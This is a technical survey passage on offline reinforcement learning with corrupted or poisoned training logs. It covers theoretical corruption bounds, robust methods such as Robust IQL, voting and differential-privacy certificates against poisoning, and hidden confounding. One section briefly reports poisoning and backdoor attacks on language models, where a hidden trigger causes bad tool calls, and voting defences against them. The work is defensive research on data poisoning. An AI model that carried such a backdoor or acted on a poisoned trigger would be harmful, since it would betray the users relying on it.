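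An online learner would try B more often. With full coverage, a learner can also treat all data alike without knowing ε, because the error from doing so is at most about ε/ξ.

This result is especially damaging when data collection is loosely specified, because the value of ε depends on how people gathered, stored and passed on the records. A user who does not know that history has no basis for choosing ε. Such logs also tend to contain rarely recorded actions, for which the assumed ε can determine what the learner does. Overestimating ε is safe, but the penalty for the assumed corruption remains however much clean data is added.

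Checking records against their originals helps if the originals exist. If a hospital compares 300 randomly chosen records with the paper charts and all of them match, it can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%. For rare actions, checking the records of those actions directly is more efficient. In the million-record example, checking a few of B's records would expose the adversary, who had to change all of them.

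### Giving uncertain records less weight

Ye and colleagues extend the theory from linear models to general classes of value functions. Let L be the logarithm of the effective number of candidate functions. With ordinary least squares, the distance between the fitted function and the correct one, added up over the data, can be as large as about √(ζ + L). To reduce it, Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by

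σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α).

The uncertainty uᵢ is the largest difference between two candidate functions at record i, relative to their total weighted difference over the dataset. It is high where few other records constrain the prediction. A record loses weight only if its uncertainty exceeds the threshold α. With these weights, the distance is at most about αζ + √L. If ζ is 10,000, L is 100 and H is 1, the theorem's α is 0.001, and the bound on the distance falls from about 100 to about 20.

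The uncertainties depend on the weights, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates both until no σᵢ² changes by more than a factor of two. On the two-action log with α at 0.1, ignoring a small constant, σ² for B's records goes from 1 to 3.2 and then to 5.6, where the algorithm stops, while σ² for A's records stays at 1. B's average remains 0.9 because its ten records all have the same weight, but they now count as fewer than two records, which more than doubles the uncertainty in B's penalty. In a model with shared features, the weights also stop a false record in a sparsely recorded region from distorting predictions elsewhere.

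This method does not detect false records. The weights depend only on the states and actions, so a false reward among hundreds of similar records keeps its full weight.

After n episodes, the shortfall is at most of the order of

H√(L/(Cn)) + ζ/(Cn),

where C measures how well the data distinguishes any two candidate functions. In linear models C is at most of the order of 1/d, which makes the corruption term dζ/n at best. Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The error is now proportional to the amount of corruption rather than its square root, and if ζ grows no faster than √n, corruption does not change the rate at which the shortfall falls.

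The bound has demanding conditions. C is positive only under full coverage, and the function class must satisfy Bellman completeness. An earlier form of the bound requires coverage only of the best policy, but its coverage measure depends on the weights. The user must also know ζ to set α.

### Models in which few features matter

The bounds so far are useless if there are more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner does not know which. It also assumes that an adversary alters a fraction ε of the trajectories.

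Pointwise penalties work badly here. To be valid, the penalty at each state-action pair must allow for the worst set of 2s features. Suppose s is 5 and each of several hundred features is on with probability 1/2. On average, five features in any fixed set of ten are on. But almost every state has at least ten features on, so the worst set for that state has all ten on. Since the worst set changes from state to state, the penalties add up to far more than they would for any single set. According to Tran and colleagues, the excess can multiply the error by a factor of order √N.

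They avoid this with an actor-critic method. It fixes a policy and then finds the lowest starting value among sparse value functions that fit the data, so only the value at the start of the episode has to be pessimistic. They compare the loss from corruption with earlier results as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last row, for a faster regression method, comes from a separate theorem.

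| Result | What the data covers | Loss from corruption | Records needed grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues; Ye and colleagues | Every direction | H³√d ε/ξ | d and H |
| Tran and colleagues | Every direction | H³s√ε/ξ | s and H |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best policy | H³√(dκε) | d and H |
| Tran and colleagues | Best policy | H³√(sκε) | s and H |
| Tran and colleagues, faster regression | Best policy | H³√(sκ) ε^(1/4) | s and H |

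In this comparison each feature may be as large as 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit the length of the whole feature vector. The formulas therefore differ from the earlier ones, and ξ can stay near 1 even when d is large.

The better of the two single-policy results for sparse models uses a regression method that searches over subsets of features, which is computationally intractable in general. The faster regression runs in polynomial time, but the critic must still find a sparse value function, and Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time way to do this without further assumptions about the data.

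### The same bounds with 50 and 512 features

Suppose ε is 1%. With 50 features, Zhang and colleagues' lower limit of dHε is half the maximum return of H, ignoring constants, so a guarantee could still be useful. With 512 features, dε is 5.1, and the limit exceeds the range of returns. In a table with 512 equally recorded pairs, the adversary could rewrite every record of five of them. To keep dε at 0.1 with 512 features, no more than about 195 records in a million could be false.

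A network's last hidden layer often has 512 units, whose outputs act as features for a final linear step. The comparison with the theorems is loose because they assume fixed features, while a network learns its features from the same corrupted data. The features may also overlap so much that the data varies in far fewer than 512 directions.

When only a few features matter, the bound can depend on their number, s, instead of the total number, d. With κ and H both at 1, the single-policy bound √(dκε) rises from 0.7 with 50 features to 2.3 with 512. If only five features matter, the sparse bound √(sκε) is 0.22 in both cases, although the faster regression gives 0.7. Under full coverage, the sparse bound can be the weaker one. With 512 features and ξ at 1, it is s√ε, or 0.5, compared with 0.23 for √d ε, so the sparse method's advantage there is needing fewer records. With ten-step episodes,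 the factor H³ raises the 0.22 to about 220, which is uninformative because the maximum return is 10.

These bounds are worst cases over all environments and attacks. A certificate computed for one training procedure on one dataset can be more informative. The deep methods below have no useful bound at this scale, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

### Robust Implicit Q-Learning

Ye and colleagues built UWMSG, a neural version of their weighting method that uses an ensemble of ten value networks and gives less weight to records on which the networks' estimates differ more. They corrupted rewards or transitions in logs from three simulated robots, either randomly or adversarially. Over the 12 settings, UWMSG's average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method with equal weights. The theory requires a known corruption level, but in these tests they tuned α.

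In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) also tested corrupted states and actions. They used the medium-replay logs of the half-cheetah, walker and hopper, and altered either the state, action, reward or next state in 30% of the records. Random corruption added noise on the scale of one standard deviation. Adversarial corruption reversed the sign of rewards and used previously trained value networks to find damaging changes to the other elements.

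Plain imitation lost only 0.4% of its score under random corruption, but its score was already low. Among the existing offline methods, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) held up best. IQL fits the value of each state to the higher-valued actions recorded there, then imitates the recorded actions with weights proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's value minus the state's value. A false value can make IQL imitate the wrong records, but it is trained to imitate only recorded actions. Yang and colleagues found that this weighted imitation contributed more to IQL's robustness than its method of fitting values.

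They also proved a bound on the damage, proportional to √(ζ/N)/(1 − γ)², using their own definition of ζ. The bound is far too loose to explain the test results. If γ is 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and coverage is perfect, the bound exceeds the maximum return of 100 when one reward in 80,000 is wrong by 1. The proof also assumes that IQL has found the correct optimal values despite the corruption.

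IQL failed when the next states were corrupted. A corrupted next state can lie far from any real one. The value network may output an extreme number there, and this number enters the training target. Yang and colleagues made three changes to IQL and called the result Robust IQL.

The method first normalises observations by subtracting the mean from every state and next state and dividing by the standard deviation, so that no single sensor dominates because of its units. Normalisation improved IQL's average score under all the kinds of corruption.

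The second is to replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it. Suppose ten records give a target of 50 for an action, and an eleventh, with a false next state, gives 1,050. Minimizing the squared error gives the mean, about 141. Minimizing the Huber loss with δ at 1 gives 50.1, because the false record affects the estimate no more than a record with an error of 1 would. Yang and colleagues prove that the Huber loss recovers the correct values with enough data, even if the errors are sometimes extreme, as long as they average to zero. An adversary who pushes every target in the same direction would violate that condition.

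The third change is to the ensemble. Standard IQL trains two action-value networks and uses the lower estimate, which penalises false records because the networks tend to disagree on them. With false next states, however, the estimates kept falling to large negative values. Robust IQL trains more networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates instead of the minimum, so the user can adjust the penalty. Most ensembles in offline learning penalise actions that are not in the dataset, but this one penalises suspicious records within it.

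The following averages over the three robots come from Yang and colleagues' results. The first number in each cell is for random corruption and the second for adversarial corruption.

| Altered element | Imitation | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 / 22.9 | 23.7 / 48.3 | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 |
| Action | 25.7 / 11.6 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 |
| Reward | 23.8 / 23.8 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 |
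| Next state | 23.8 / 23.8 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 |
| Average | 23.7 / 20.5 | 35.5 / 26.6 | 43.6 / 33.1 | 60.0 / 56.2 |

The largest gain is for false next states, which the Huber loss was meant to address. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four elements at once and removed one component at a time, removing the Huber loss hurt performance the most.

Robust IQL does not always score highest. It scored 27 with random errors in the half-cheetah's states, below plain imitation's 33, and 51 with adversarial errors in the hopper's states, below CQL's 78.

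These attacks corrupt 30% of the records, compared with 1% in the theoretical example, but they are weaker in that they choose the records at random. Reversing the sign of the reward in a random 30% of the records multiplies the average reward for every state-action pair by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The adversary in the proofs would concentrate all the corruption on a few rare actions.

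### Flatter minima and random actions

Random errors in the recorded state were the hardest kind for Robust IQL. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) suspect that false records create sharp minima, settings of the network's weights where the training loss is low but rises steeply nearby. Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find flatter minima. At each update, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Xu and Chen use it only for the state-value network, where it helped most in a preliminary test.

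They corrupted 30% of the records in the same three logs. Half the settings had errors only in the states. The others were mixtures, with separate 30% samples for states, actions and rewards, so only about a third of the records remained untouched. The average scores were:

| Method | Random, standard | Random, sharpness-aware | Adversarial, standard | Sharpness-aware, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
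| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all 12 settings. Robust IQL's score fell in four of its 12, including a drop from 60 to 50 on the hopper with adversarial mixtures, although Xu and Chen describe the gains as consistent for both methods. Each score averages only three training runs, and some vary widely. Xu and Chen chose ρ separately for each robot, method and type of attack, with values from 0.1 to 1. A user with only a corrupted log would have no obvious way to do this.

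*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh et al., 2026) changes the policy network instead. In its method, DriftQL, the network takes a state and random noise as input, and generates 32 candidate actions for each recorded state during training. One part of the training loss pulls every candidate towards the recorded action and pushes the candidates away from each other. Without the push, all candidates would move towards the average recorded action, which would mean hitting the obstacle in the earlier example of drivers avoiding one. Another part of the loss favours actions with high estimated values.

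To test robustness, Houssaini and colleagues replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the collector's actions with random ones on two simulated tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm and steering a four-legged robot through a large maze. With clean data, DriftQL succeeded 93% of the time on the cube task, slightly below the best method's 97%, and 95% of the time in the maze, where the next best method, ReBRAC, reached 91%. With random actions, DriftQL had the highest success rate on the cube task at all three levels. In the maze, ReBRAC did better than DriftQL at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%.

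This test involves less corruption than its name suggests. Houssaini and colleagues changed the rule for collecting data, so the robot carried out the random actions and the log accurately records what happened next. ζ is therefore zero by Ye and colleagues' measure. The experiment shows that DriftQL tolerates random actions during data collection, but it doesn't test how DriftQL would handle false records.

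### Corruption that still defeats these methods

Methods still fail most clearly when the recorded states are wrong. In the comparison by Houssaini and colleagues, IQL scores 73 on clean medium-replay data for the walker. With random errors in 30% of the states, neither IQL nor Robust IQL scored above 32 in tests by Yang and colleagues or by Xu and Chen, with or without sharpness-aware training. A robust loss for the values cannot correct these records, because the policy still learns to take the recorded action in the wrong state. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the extra mismatch that corruption creates between the recorded states and those the policy later encounters.

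Adversarial mixtures are harder still for the half-cheetah and the walker. The best score on the half-cheetah was about 20, compared with 45 for IQL on clean data, and the best on the walker was about 21. CQL and standard IQL still fail on the walker and hopper when next states are adversarially corrupted, with both methods scoring below 5 on each robot. Two ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG, performed much worse on the walker when only 10% of the records had random errors in their states, rewards or next states.

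## Certificates against poisoned training data

A certificate against poisoning (the deliberate falsification of training data) gives a number for one dataset and one training procedure, for example "no six changes to these trajectories can alter this action", whereas the theoretical bounds on corruption leave out constant factors. The certificate compares the trained policy with the policies that the same procedure would produce from altered data, not with an optimal policy whose return is unknown.

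An action certificate gives a number of changes to the training data that cannot alter the policy's action in a particular state. A return certificate gives a lower bound on the total reward of an episode. If the environment has no randomness and every state in an episode has an action certificate of at least six, six changes cannot alter the episode. A larger attack may alter an action, which may then lead the policy into states without computed certificates.

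### Voting among separately trained policies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, presented the first framework for certifying offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning. It works as follows:

1. Split the trajectories into parts, using a fixed formula that looks only at the trajectory itself. For Atari games, the formula adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by the number of parts.
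2. Train a separate policy on each part, with any offline algorithm.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes. A fixed order of actions settles ties.

With this formula, adding or removing a trajectory affects exactly one part. If the split depended on the trajectories' order in the file, deleting one could shift all the later ones into different parts and change every policy.

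Suppose 50 policies vote in some state, with 30 for braking, 18 for steering and 2 for accelerating. The certificate is based on the worst case, where a single change to a part gives the attacker full control of its policy. For each changed part, the attacker can then move one vote from braking to steering, which narrows the gap of 12 by 2. With six parts changed the vote is 24 to 24, and with seven it is 23 to 25. The certificate is therefore six if ties go to braking, and five if they go to steering.

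Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because it removes the old trajectory from one part of the data and may add the new one to another. A certificate of six changes therefore covers six added trajectories but only three replacements.

Wu and colleagues prove that this count is the highest that can be guaranteed for every learning algorithm, because with some algorithms one more change flips the vote. With an ordinary algorithm, one false trajectory may not be enough to control a policy, so the vote may withstand more changes.

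With 50 parts, no certificate can exceed 25. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the average certificate with the standard value-learning algorithm DQN was 16.8 for 50 parts and 9.9 for 30. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, it was only 2.1 for 50 parts. Using more parts raises the maximum certificate but leaves less data for each policy. On Freeway, the vote scored 11.0, compared with 12.0 for one policy trained on all the data. On Breakout, it scored 60, compared with 98, although scores there varied greatly between runs.

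Close votes are easy to overturn, and adding up the votes from several recent steps can help. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split 3 to 3 in the current state, so a single change can alter the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, and the certificate rises to two. This helps in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep walking. In Breakout, the paddle must change direction often, and voting over four steps cut the score from 60 to 15.

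### A tree of possible episodes

Wu and colleagues bound the return by searching through the episodes that an attack could cause. Without an attack, the policy follows a single path from the start, and the return along it is the initial bound. The search finds the smallest number of changes to the training data that can alter an action somewhere on this path, follows each new branch to its end, and lowers the bound to the worst return found. It repeats this for larger and larger attacks.

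Suppose the path contains one state with a vote of 30 to 18 and another with a vote of 26 to 22, and ties go to the leading action. Two changes cannot affect the return. Three can flip the closer vote, so the search must explore what would follow. Seven can flip both, since the same changes can count in both states: a policy trained on an altered part may behave differently everywhere. However, the attacker must choose one set of parts for the whole episode, while the search allows a different set in each state, so the bound may be lower than the worst return any attack can cause.

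With more than two actions, the search must also determine which actions an attack can force. If the votes are 10, 9 and 1, changing five votes can make the second action win but not the third. The third would have at most six votes, and the other two would still share at least 14, so one of them would have at least seven.

The method needs a finite list of actions because each action becomes a branch, and continuous actions such as motor torques would give infinitely many branches. It also needs a deterministic environment, in which each action leads to one next state. With random outcomes, one run of the simulator would not show all the states that can follow. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating each action many times to find the likely outcomes, but the resulting bound would hold only with high probability.

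Even in a deterministic game, the tree can grow quickly. If an attack could force any of three actions at each of ten successive steps, there would be 59,049 branches. Wu and colleagues therefore certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. Over those steps, the unattacked policy earned 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

### Limiting the influence of each record

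Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the tree by making the training itself insensitive to small changes in the data. They use differential privacy, a criterion that researchers developed to protect the people whose records appear in a dataset. A randomised training procedure satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if

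Pr[ training on D gives a policy in S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ training on D′ gives a policy in S ] + δ

for every set of policies S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by at most the allowed number of changes. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the fraction of false records. If ε and δ are small, someone who sees the trained policy can learn little about whether a particular record was in the data. An attacker who falsifies that record can do little to the policy, for the same reason.

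Training meets the criterion through clipping and noise. At each step, the procedure draws a random batch of transitions, computes a gradient for each one, and clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit before updating the network. Clipping limits how much one transition can affect the update, and the noise masks the remaining effect. To protect against changes to whole trajectories, the procedure instead trains a copy of the network on each sampled trajectory, clips the total change in its weights, and adds noise to the average change.

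To derive the bound on the return, suppose the return always lies between 0 and b. Let J be the average return after training on the original data, and J̃ the average after training on the poisoned data. Both averages are over the randomness in training and in the environment.

1. The privacy inequality applies to the set of policies whose expected return exceeds any level t. The probability of exceeding t with the original data is therefore at most e^ε times the probability with the poisoned data, plus δ.
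2. Adding up these probabilities over all t from 0 to b gives the average returns, so J ≤ e^ε J̃ + bδ.
3. Rearranging gives J̃ ≥ e^(−ε) (J − bδ).

With J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the floor is 0.607 × 79, or about 48. The argument does not require discrete actions or a deterministic environment.

The floor drops quickly as the number of changes grows. Suppose these values of ε and δ hold for ten changes. A dataset with 20 changes is ten changes away from one with ten, so the bound applies a second time, with 48 in place of 80. The floor is then about 28 for 20 changes, 17 for 30 and 9 for 40, and it reaches zero before 80 changes.

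For most of their results, Liu and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks privacy loss over many training steps more tightly than the ordinary version. Its floor is e^(−ε) × J × (J/b)^(1/(α − 1)), where α is a parameter above 1 and ε is calculated differently. On Freeway with a medium amount of noise, DQN's action certificate averaged 58.7 trajectories with the Rényi version and 0.7 with the ordinary one.

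Action certificates again come from a vote, but now all the policies train on the same data with different random noise. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, an action that 90% of trained policies prefer keeps at least 54% of the vote after the attack, and a rival action with 10% can rise to at most 17%, so the first action still wins. A lead of 60% to 36% is not enough, because the attack could change the shares to 36% and 60%. The certificate must also allow for sampling error. If all 50 policies agree in a game with three actions, this shows only that at least about 85% of all policies trained this way would choose that action.

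### The cost of the noise

Liu and colleagues tested Freeway and Breakout with DQN and C51, an algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of returns. They also tested the half-cheetah, which has continuous actions, with IQL. Each dataset had two million transitions. Noise reduced the average return on clean data as follows:

| Task and algorithm | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
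|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 |
| Half-cheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

The return certificate starts from the noisy policy's return, so this loss comes on top of whatever an attack might take.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the voting method of Wu and colleagues, run with 50 parts. On Freeway with DQN, medium noise gave about the same return as voting, and the average action certificate was 58.7 trajectories, compared with 10.1 for voting. On Breakout the gain was small, from 6.6 to 7.6. The paper's claim that its certificates are about five times larger refers to the largest certificate in any state.

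They also attacked the half-cheetah policy by falsifying the rewards in some trajectories. With 10% of the trajectories altered, the certified floor was 48.8, and the measured return was 79.7 with random rewards and 68.5 with negated ones. With 20% altered, the floor was 23.2 and the returns were 75.9 and 61.0, respectively. Worst-case floors should lie below such measurements, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the attacks may have been weak. Offline learners often do well even when every reward is negated, and a stronger attack might bring the return closer to the floor.

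### What 7% and 0.008% count

In Liu and colleagues' main result, the return on Freeway stays above half its original value with up to 7% of the training trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for the earlier method. However, the datasets behind the two figures differ greatly in size.

Liu and colleagues had 976 Freeway trajectories, and their exact figure of 7.17% is 70 of them. The 0.008% cannot refer to the same dataset, since it would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. Wu and colleagues had 121,892 trajectories, of which 0.008% is about ten. The improvement is therefore from about ten trajectories to 70, a factor of seven, although the percentages differ by a factor of about 900. On Breakout, 2.05% is about 75 trajectories and 0.0075% is about 16.

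A percentage of the dataset is a poor measure for the voting method, because the method's certificates depend on the number of parts the data is split into. If the dataset doubles but is still split into 50 parts, the method can still certify against at most 25 changes, which is now half the percentage. If voting also tolerated ten changes on the smaller dataset, that would be about 1% of that dataset.

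Other differences favour the newer method. Its floor applies to the expected return of full episodes, not to the first 400 steps from one starting point. Liu and colleagues also count an altered trajectory as one change, while Wu and colleagues count it as two. However, in privacy calculations for this type of noise, one change usually means adding or removing a record. Under that convention, 70 changes would cover only 35 replacements.

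The 7% figure also does not apply to scattered transitions. For the same floor, Liu and colleagues report that the number of altered transitions that can be tolerated is about ten times the number of trajectories. On Freeway, that would be roughly 700 out of two million transitions, or 0.035%. An attacker who can edit a few hundred transitions of their choice is therefore a more serious threat than the 7% figure suggests.

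### When the dataset may already be poisoned

Both certificates start from a clean dataset and describe what would happen if someone altered it, but a company that bought its logs may hold a dataset that someone has already altered.

Part of the guarantee carries over because the number of changes separating the clean data from the poisoned data is the same in either direction. Suppose the company's data gives a vote of 30 to 18 for braking. If the seller made at most six changes, the clean data would also have led to braking, assuming ties go to braking. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also point out that splitting and voting does not require clean training data.

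The privacy inequality also works in both directions. In the earlier example, if the company measures an average return of 40, training on the clean data would give between about 24 and 67. A measured return of 80 gives an upper limit of 133, which is uninformative because the maximum is 100.

The user cannot work out from symmetry how many changes an attacker made, and has to supply a limit, as with the theoretical bounds. For example, an attacker who altered 30 of the 50 parts could produce a vote of 40 to 8 for a harmful action. The certificate would then be 16, which is correct because 16 further changes could not reverse the vote, but the clean dataset would lie outside that range.

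The return floor also adds little for a policy trained on the suspect data, because the company has to measure that policy's return to compute the floor. The floor is more useful before contractors start maintaining the file, when a company with a verified dataset could calculate how much harm a given number of edits would do if it retrained on the result.

Measuring J requires running the trained policies in an unaltered environment, which is possible in a simulator but may not be in a hospital. Estimating J from the log instead would make the certificate depend on the records it is meant to guard against. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies, ran each for ten episodes, and applied a standard inequality for distributions estimated from independent samples. With these 500 results and 99.9% confidence, the inequality lowers the estimate of J by up to 8.7% of the maximum return. In the example,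 J falls from 80 to 71.3 and the floor from 48 to 43.

The 500 results are not fully independent, because each policy's ten episodes depend on the same training run. If those ten episodes always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 50 and the floor would be about 31. The floor also applies to the average over training runs, so a single network chosen for deployment could fall below it.

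### Certificates published in 2026

Recent work on certificates mostly concerns language models and image classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker trained language models on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on each token, the unit of text that a model generates. They distinguished attacks that change the output at all from attacks that force a particular harmful output. If three tokens have 10, 9 and 1 votes, changing one vote can stop the first from winning, but making the third win takes at least six changes. They certified an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In simulated backdoor attacks, where a hidden trigger causes the bad behaviour, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method is still slow because it runs many models for every token.

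Other researchers have tightened the two basic methods. Voting certificates assume that one false record gives an attacker control of a whole part of the data, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how much each part's classifier can change when an attacker flips labels. With wide enough networks, splitting the data into a few parts sometimes gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many. A similar calculation for offline reinforcement learning would have to track how a false reward affects repeated value updates.

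*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) considers the smallest valid δ for every ε, rather than a single pair, and chooses the pair that gives the strongest certificate. Its certificates also cover an attacker who alters both the training data and the input at run time. The experiments use image classifiers, but the bound on return, e^(−ε)(J − bδ), has the same form, so the user could maximise it over ε in the same way.

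*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises which reinforcement learning environments with a linear structure are vulnerable to false rewards. Some are naturally robust to this attack, but the result does not certify a particular neural network trained on a particular dataset.

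## Hidden causes of the recorded actions

Records can mislead a learner even when nobody has altered them. Suppose a doctor gives the strongest treatment to the sickest patients. The log then links that treatment with poor outcomes. If the log omits how sick each patient was, a learner cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the illness. Severity is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome.

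### A better treatment that looks worse

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one. An infusion works better than a tablet for both groups. The doctor judges severity by eye and never writes it down.

| | Recovery with infusion | Recovery with tablet | Share given the infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Severe cases | 0.50 | 0.30 | 90% |
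| Average in the log | 0.54 | 0.75 | |
| Average if every patient got it | 0.70 | 0.55 | |

Nine in ten infusion patients were severe cases, so the infusion's recorded recovery rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. A learner that chooses treatments by the recorded averages gives everyone the tablet, and 55% of patients recover instead of 70%.

More records don't help. With a million patients, the averages are within about 0.002 of 0.54 and 0.75, so a pessimistic learner also chooses the tablet. Each treatment accounts for half the log, so coverage is good. A trial that assigned just 400 patients by coin toss would very probably show that the infusion is better.

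Imitating the doctor can also lead to worse outcomes than the doctor's own. The doctor's patients recover 64.5% of the time. A policy that copies the recorded proportions without seeing severity gives the infusion to a random half of the patients, and 62.5% of all patients recover.

The same log could come from a hospital where severity plays no part and the true recovery rates are 0.54 and 0.75. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call explanations that fit the same log compatible worlds. Two compatible worlds can have different best actions, and no amount of data from the same collector can distinguish them.

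The collector's skill can also distort value estimates over many steps. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a robot walking down a hallway that must match its step size to a changing requirement that the log omits. At the start of the hallway, the best achievable return is 5.0 if the robot is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable. Standard methods estimate 10 for both from a skilled demonstrator's log. When the demonstrator always picks the wrong step while unstable, they estimate −23 for the unstable robot and −42 for the stable one, so stability appears harmful.

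### Bounds without assumptions about the hidden cause

A log still limits what the true averages can be. Suppose a collector chose action X 70% of the time, with an average reward of 0.8, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. On each occasion, X would have given some reward. On 70% of occasions the log shows that reward. On the other 30% it is unknown, and a hidden cause could make it anything from 0 to 1. X's true mean therefore lies between

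0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action makes up a share p of the records with an average recorded reward of m, its true mean reward lies between pm and pm + (1 − p). The interval's width, 1 − p, is the share of occasions when the collector chose another action. A larger log makes the estimates of p and m more precise but does not narrow the interval. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1989.

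Suppose the collector chose action Y the other 30% of the time, with an average reward of 0.9. Y's true mean reward then lies between 0.27 and 0.97. This interval overlaps the other action's, so we can't conclude that either action is better.

The intervals from one collector's log always overlap. X's lower limit is at most X's share of the records, and Y's upper limit is at least 1 minus Y's share, which cannot be smaller than X's share. The lower limits also add up to the collector's average reward (0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83), so they cannot show that a new policy beats the collector.

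A cautious learner can still choose the action with the highest lower limit, which is X here. In the hospital example, the intervals for the recovery rate are 0.27 to 0.77 for the infusion and 0.375 to 0.875 for the tablet, so the learner picks the tablet, even though it is the worse treatment. Its guarantee of at least 37.5% recovery is correct but not very useful.

Data from a second collector with different habits can show which treatment is better. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. One hospital gives X to 90% of its patients, with an average outcome of 0.8 among them, and another gives Y to 90%, with an average of 0.6. X's true mean is then at least 0.72, and Y's is at most 0.64. X is therefore better, provided that both hospitals treat the same mix of patients and each treatment works equally well at both. Pooling the two logs without hospital labels would lose this information.

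### The causal Bellman equation

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the lower limit to sequences of decisions. Let p(a | s) be the share of records in state s with action a, r̄(s, a) the recorded average reward, and V(s) the highest Q(s, a) in state s. Their causal Bellman equation is

The value of action a in state s is a weighted sum of an average case and a worst case:

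Q(s, a) = p(a | s) × [ r̄(s, a) + γ × average V(s′) ] + (1 − p(a | s)) × [ r_min + γ × min V ].

Here p(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s in the recorded data, and γ is the discount factor. The first term uses the average reward and the average value of the next state. The second term covers the remaining probability and uses the lowest reward and the lowest state value.

The average is over recorded next states, r_min is the lowest possible reward, and min V is the value of the worst state. When the collector chose a, the equation uses the logged outcomes. For all other occasions, it assumes that a would have given the lowest reward and led to the worst state.

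Repeated updates converge to a single solution if every action has a positive probability in every state. Li and colleagues prove that this solution never exceeds the best achievable return. The policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value also achieves a return at least as high as the estimated value.

The bound can become very loose over long episodes. Suppose the choice between X and Y repeats in a single state, γ is 0.99, and the log also contains a crash state worth 0. The collector never crashes from the first state and earns a return of 83. But in the equation, a crash occurs on 30% of steps, so V = 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.99V), or about 1.8. Even if the collector had chosen X 99% of the time, with the same average reward, the bound would be only about 40.

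The proof also assumes that the environment draws a new hidden variable at every step, independently of the past, but many hidden causes persist. Suppose two wards each have 50 mild and 50 severe patients. The first ward sends only its mild cases to a clinic, while the second sends everyone. The clinic has one treatment, which always cures mild cases and never cures severe ones, and its records do not show which ward a patient came from. Its recorded cure rate is 100 out of 150, or 67%. Without discounting, the equation gives 67% as a lower bound for the second ward's patients, but only 50% of them recover.

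An upper bound can help when a learner is allowed to experiment. In their work on reward shaping, Li and colleagues replace the worst reward and worst next state with the best ones, and add a bonus for moving to states with higher upper bounds. The bonus does not change which policy is best, though a loose bound may slow learning. When they have several logs, they use the lowest upper bound for each state. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) applies the idea to continuous actions. In its tests, a standard learner with partial observations reached less than half the performance of one with complete observations, and adding good-quality offline data did not help.

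### Causal-DQN and twelve masked Atari games

Causal-DQN trains a neural network on the causal Bellman equation. Ordinary DQN uses each record (s, a, r, s′) to update the value of the recorded action only. Causal-DQN updates every action available in s:

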